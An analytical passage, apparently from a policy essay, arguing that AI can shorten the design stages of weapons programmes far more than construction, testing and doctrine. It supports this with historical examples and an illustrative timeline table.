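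Pruet and colleagues assume the tenfold rate and decline to predict whether or when it will happen. Their scenario describes what scientists would know, but a navy would still have to build the sensors and spread them across an ocean. The scenario also adds little independent support to the Los Alamos paper, because Pruet worked on both.

The OpenAI paper fairly presents both sides of the disagreement over whether AI will speed up science. Microsoft's chief executive wants AI to compress 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that AI could even slow science, because researchers might keep wrong theories for longer if AI helps them make better predictions from those theories. Few measurements existed to settle the question when the paper appeared in February 2026.

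Military leaders interviewed for the paper often thought that adopting AI would matter more than the technology itself. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared the armed forces to someone at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut". A country ahead in AI could therefore lose much of its advantage to a rival that used AI better.

### What AI shortens least

AI does the least to speed up physical work, such as building ships. The US Navy began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031. Better design tools would not speed up the welding that remains. AI may even delay some weapons by adding to demand for what the same factories make. Builders of unmanned ships, for example, need engines that manufacturers also sell to data centres as generators.

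Physical tests can take longer than planned. The US Army's THAAD missile defence system got its first contract in 1992 and began tests in 1995, but years of failures delayed its entry into service until 2008. Simulation might have caught some of the faults earlier. But the manufacturer blamed the failures on rushed development and poor quality control, and using simulation to improve a design does not prevent careless manufacturing.

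Users then have to learn how to fight with the weapon. After the invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq, the Army and Marine Corps took several years to start serious work on new doctrine for fighting insurgents. The decision to buy can also be slow. Steckler notes that commanders waited years for mine-resistant vehicles after their first urgent requests, though Tate counts these vehicles among the things the Pentagon fielded quickly.

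Suppose a weapon takes 12 years from commitment to initial capability, about GAO's average for the largest American programmes, and AI makes research and design ten times as fast. Suppose also that the stages follow one another. The shares in the table are invented for illustration.

| Stage | Assumed share | Years now | Years with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, design and software | 33% | 4 | 0.4 |
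| Materials, factories and construction | 25% | 3 | 3 |
| Physical tests | 25% | 3 | 3 |
| Training and doctrine | 17% | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 100% | 12 | 8.4 |

If design took up four years of a 12-year programme and AI made it ten times faster, the programme would be 30 per cent shorter. Even if design took no time, the programme would still last eight years. The result depends heavily on how much of the programme is spent on design. If design took up half of the 12 years, the same speed-up would shorten the programme to 6.6 years, and if it took up three-quarters, to 3.9.

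Engineers spend part of the testing period on design work, correcting the faults they find. If these corrections took up one of the three years of testing and AI made them ten times faster too, the total would fall to 7.5 years. AI would save less time under concurrency, where construction starts before design ends. If construction had started two years before the design was finished, the programme would have taken ten years without AI, and faster design could save at most two of them.

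AI would probably have saved the Soviet and Chinese bomb projects little time, since both spent longer producing fissile material than designing the bomb. It could save much more in modern programmes that need a lot of software. Tate found that software development may set a minimum length for the whole project. Engineers would still have to test AI-written code on the real weapon, and faster coding would do little to speed up work on Sentinel's silos, which caused much of that programme's trouble.

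A state with a lead in AI could choose to develop weapons that need little construction, such as a cyberattack, a code-breaking method or new software for drones it already has. Most of the work on these is design, so faster design would speed up most of their development.

Generous and colleagues worry most that a rival might use AI to find a weakness in an American weapon within months, while even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. They suggest preparing many weapons that do not share the same weaknesses, though they admit that this could start an arms race.
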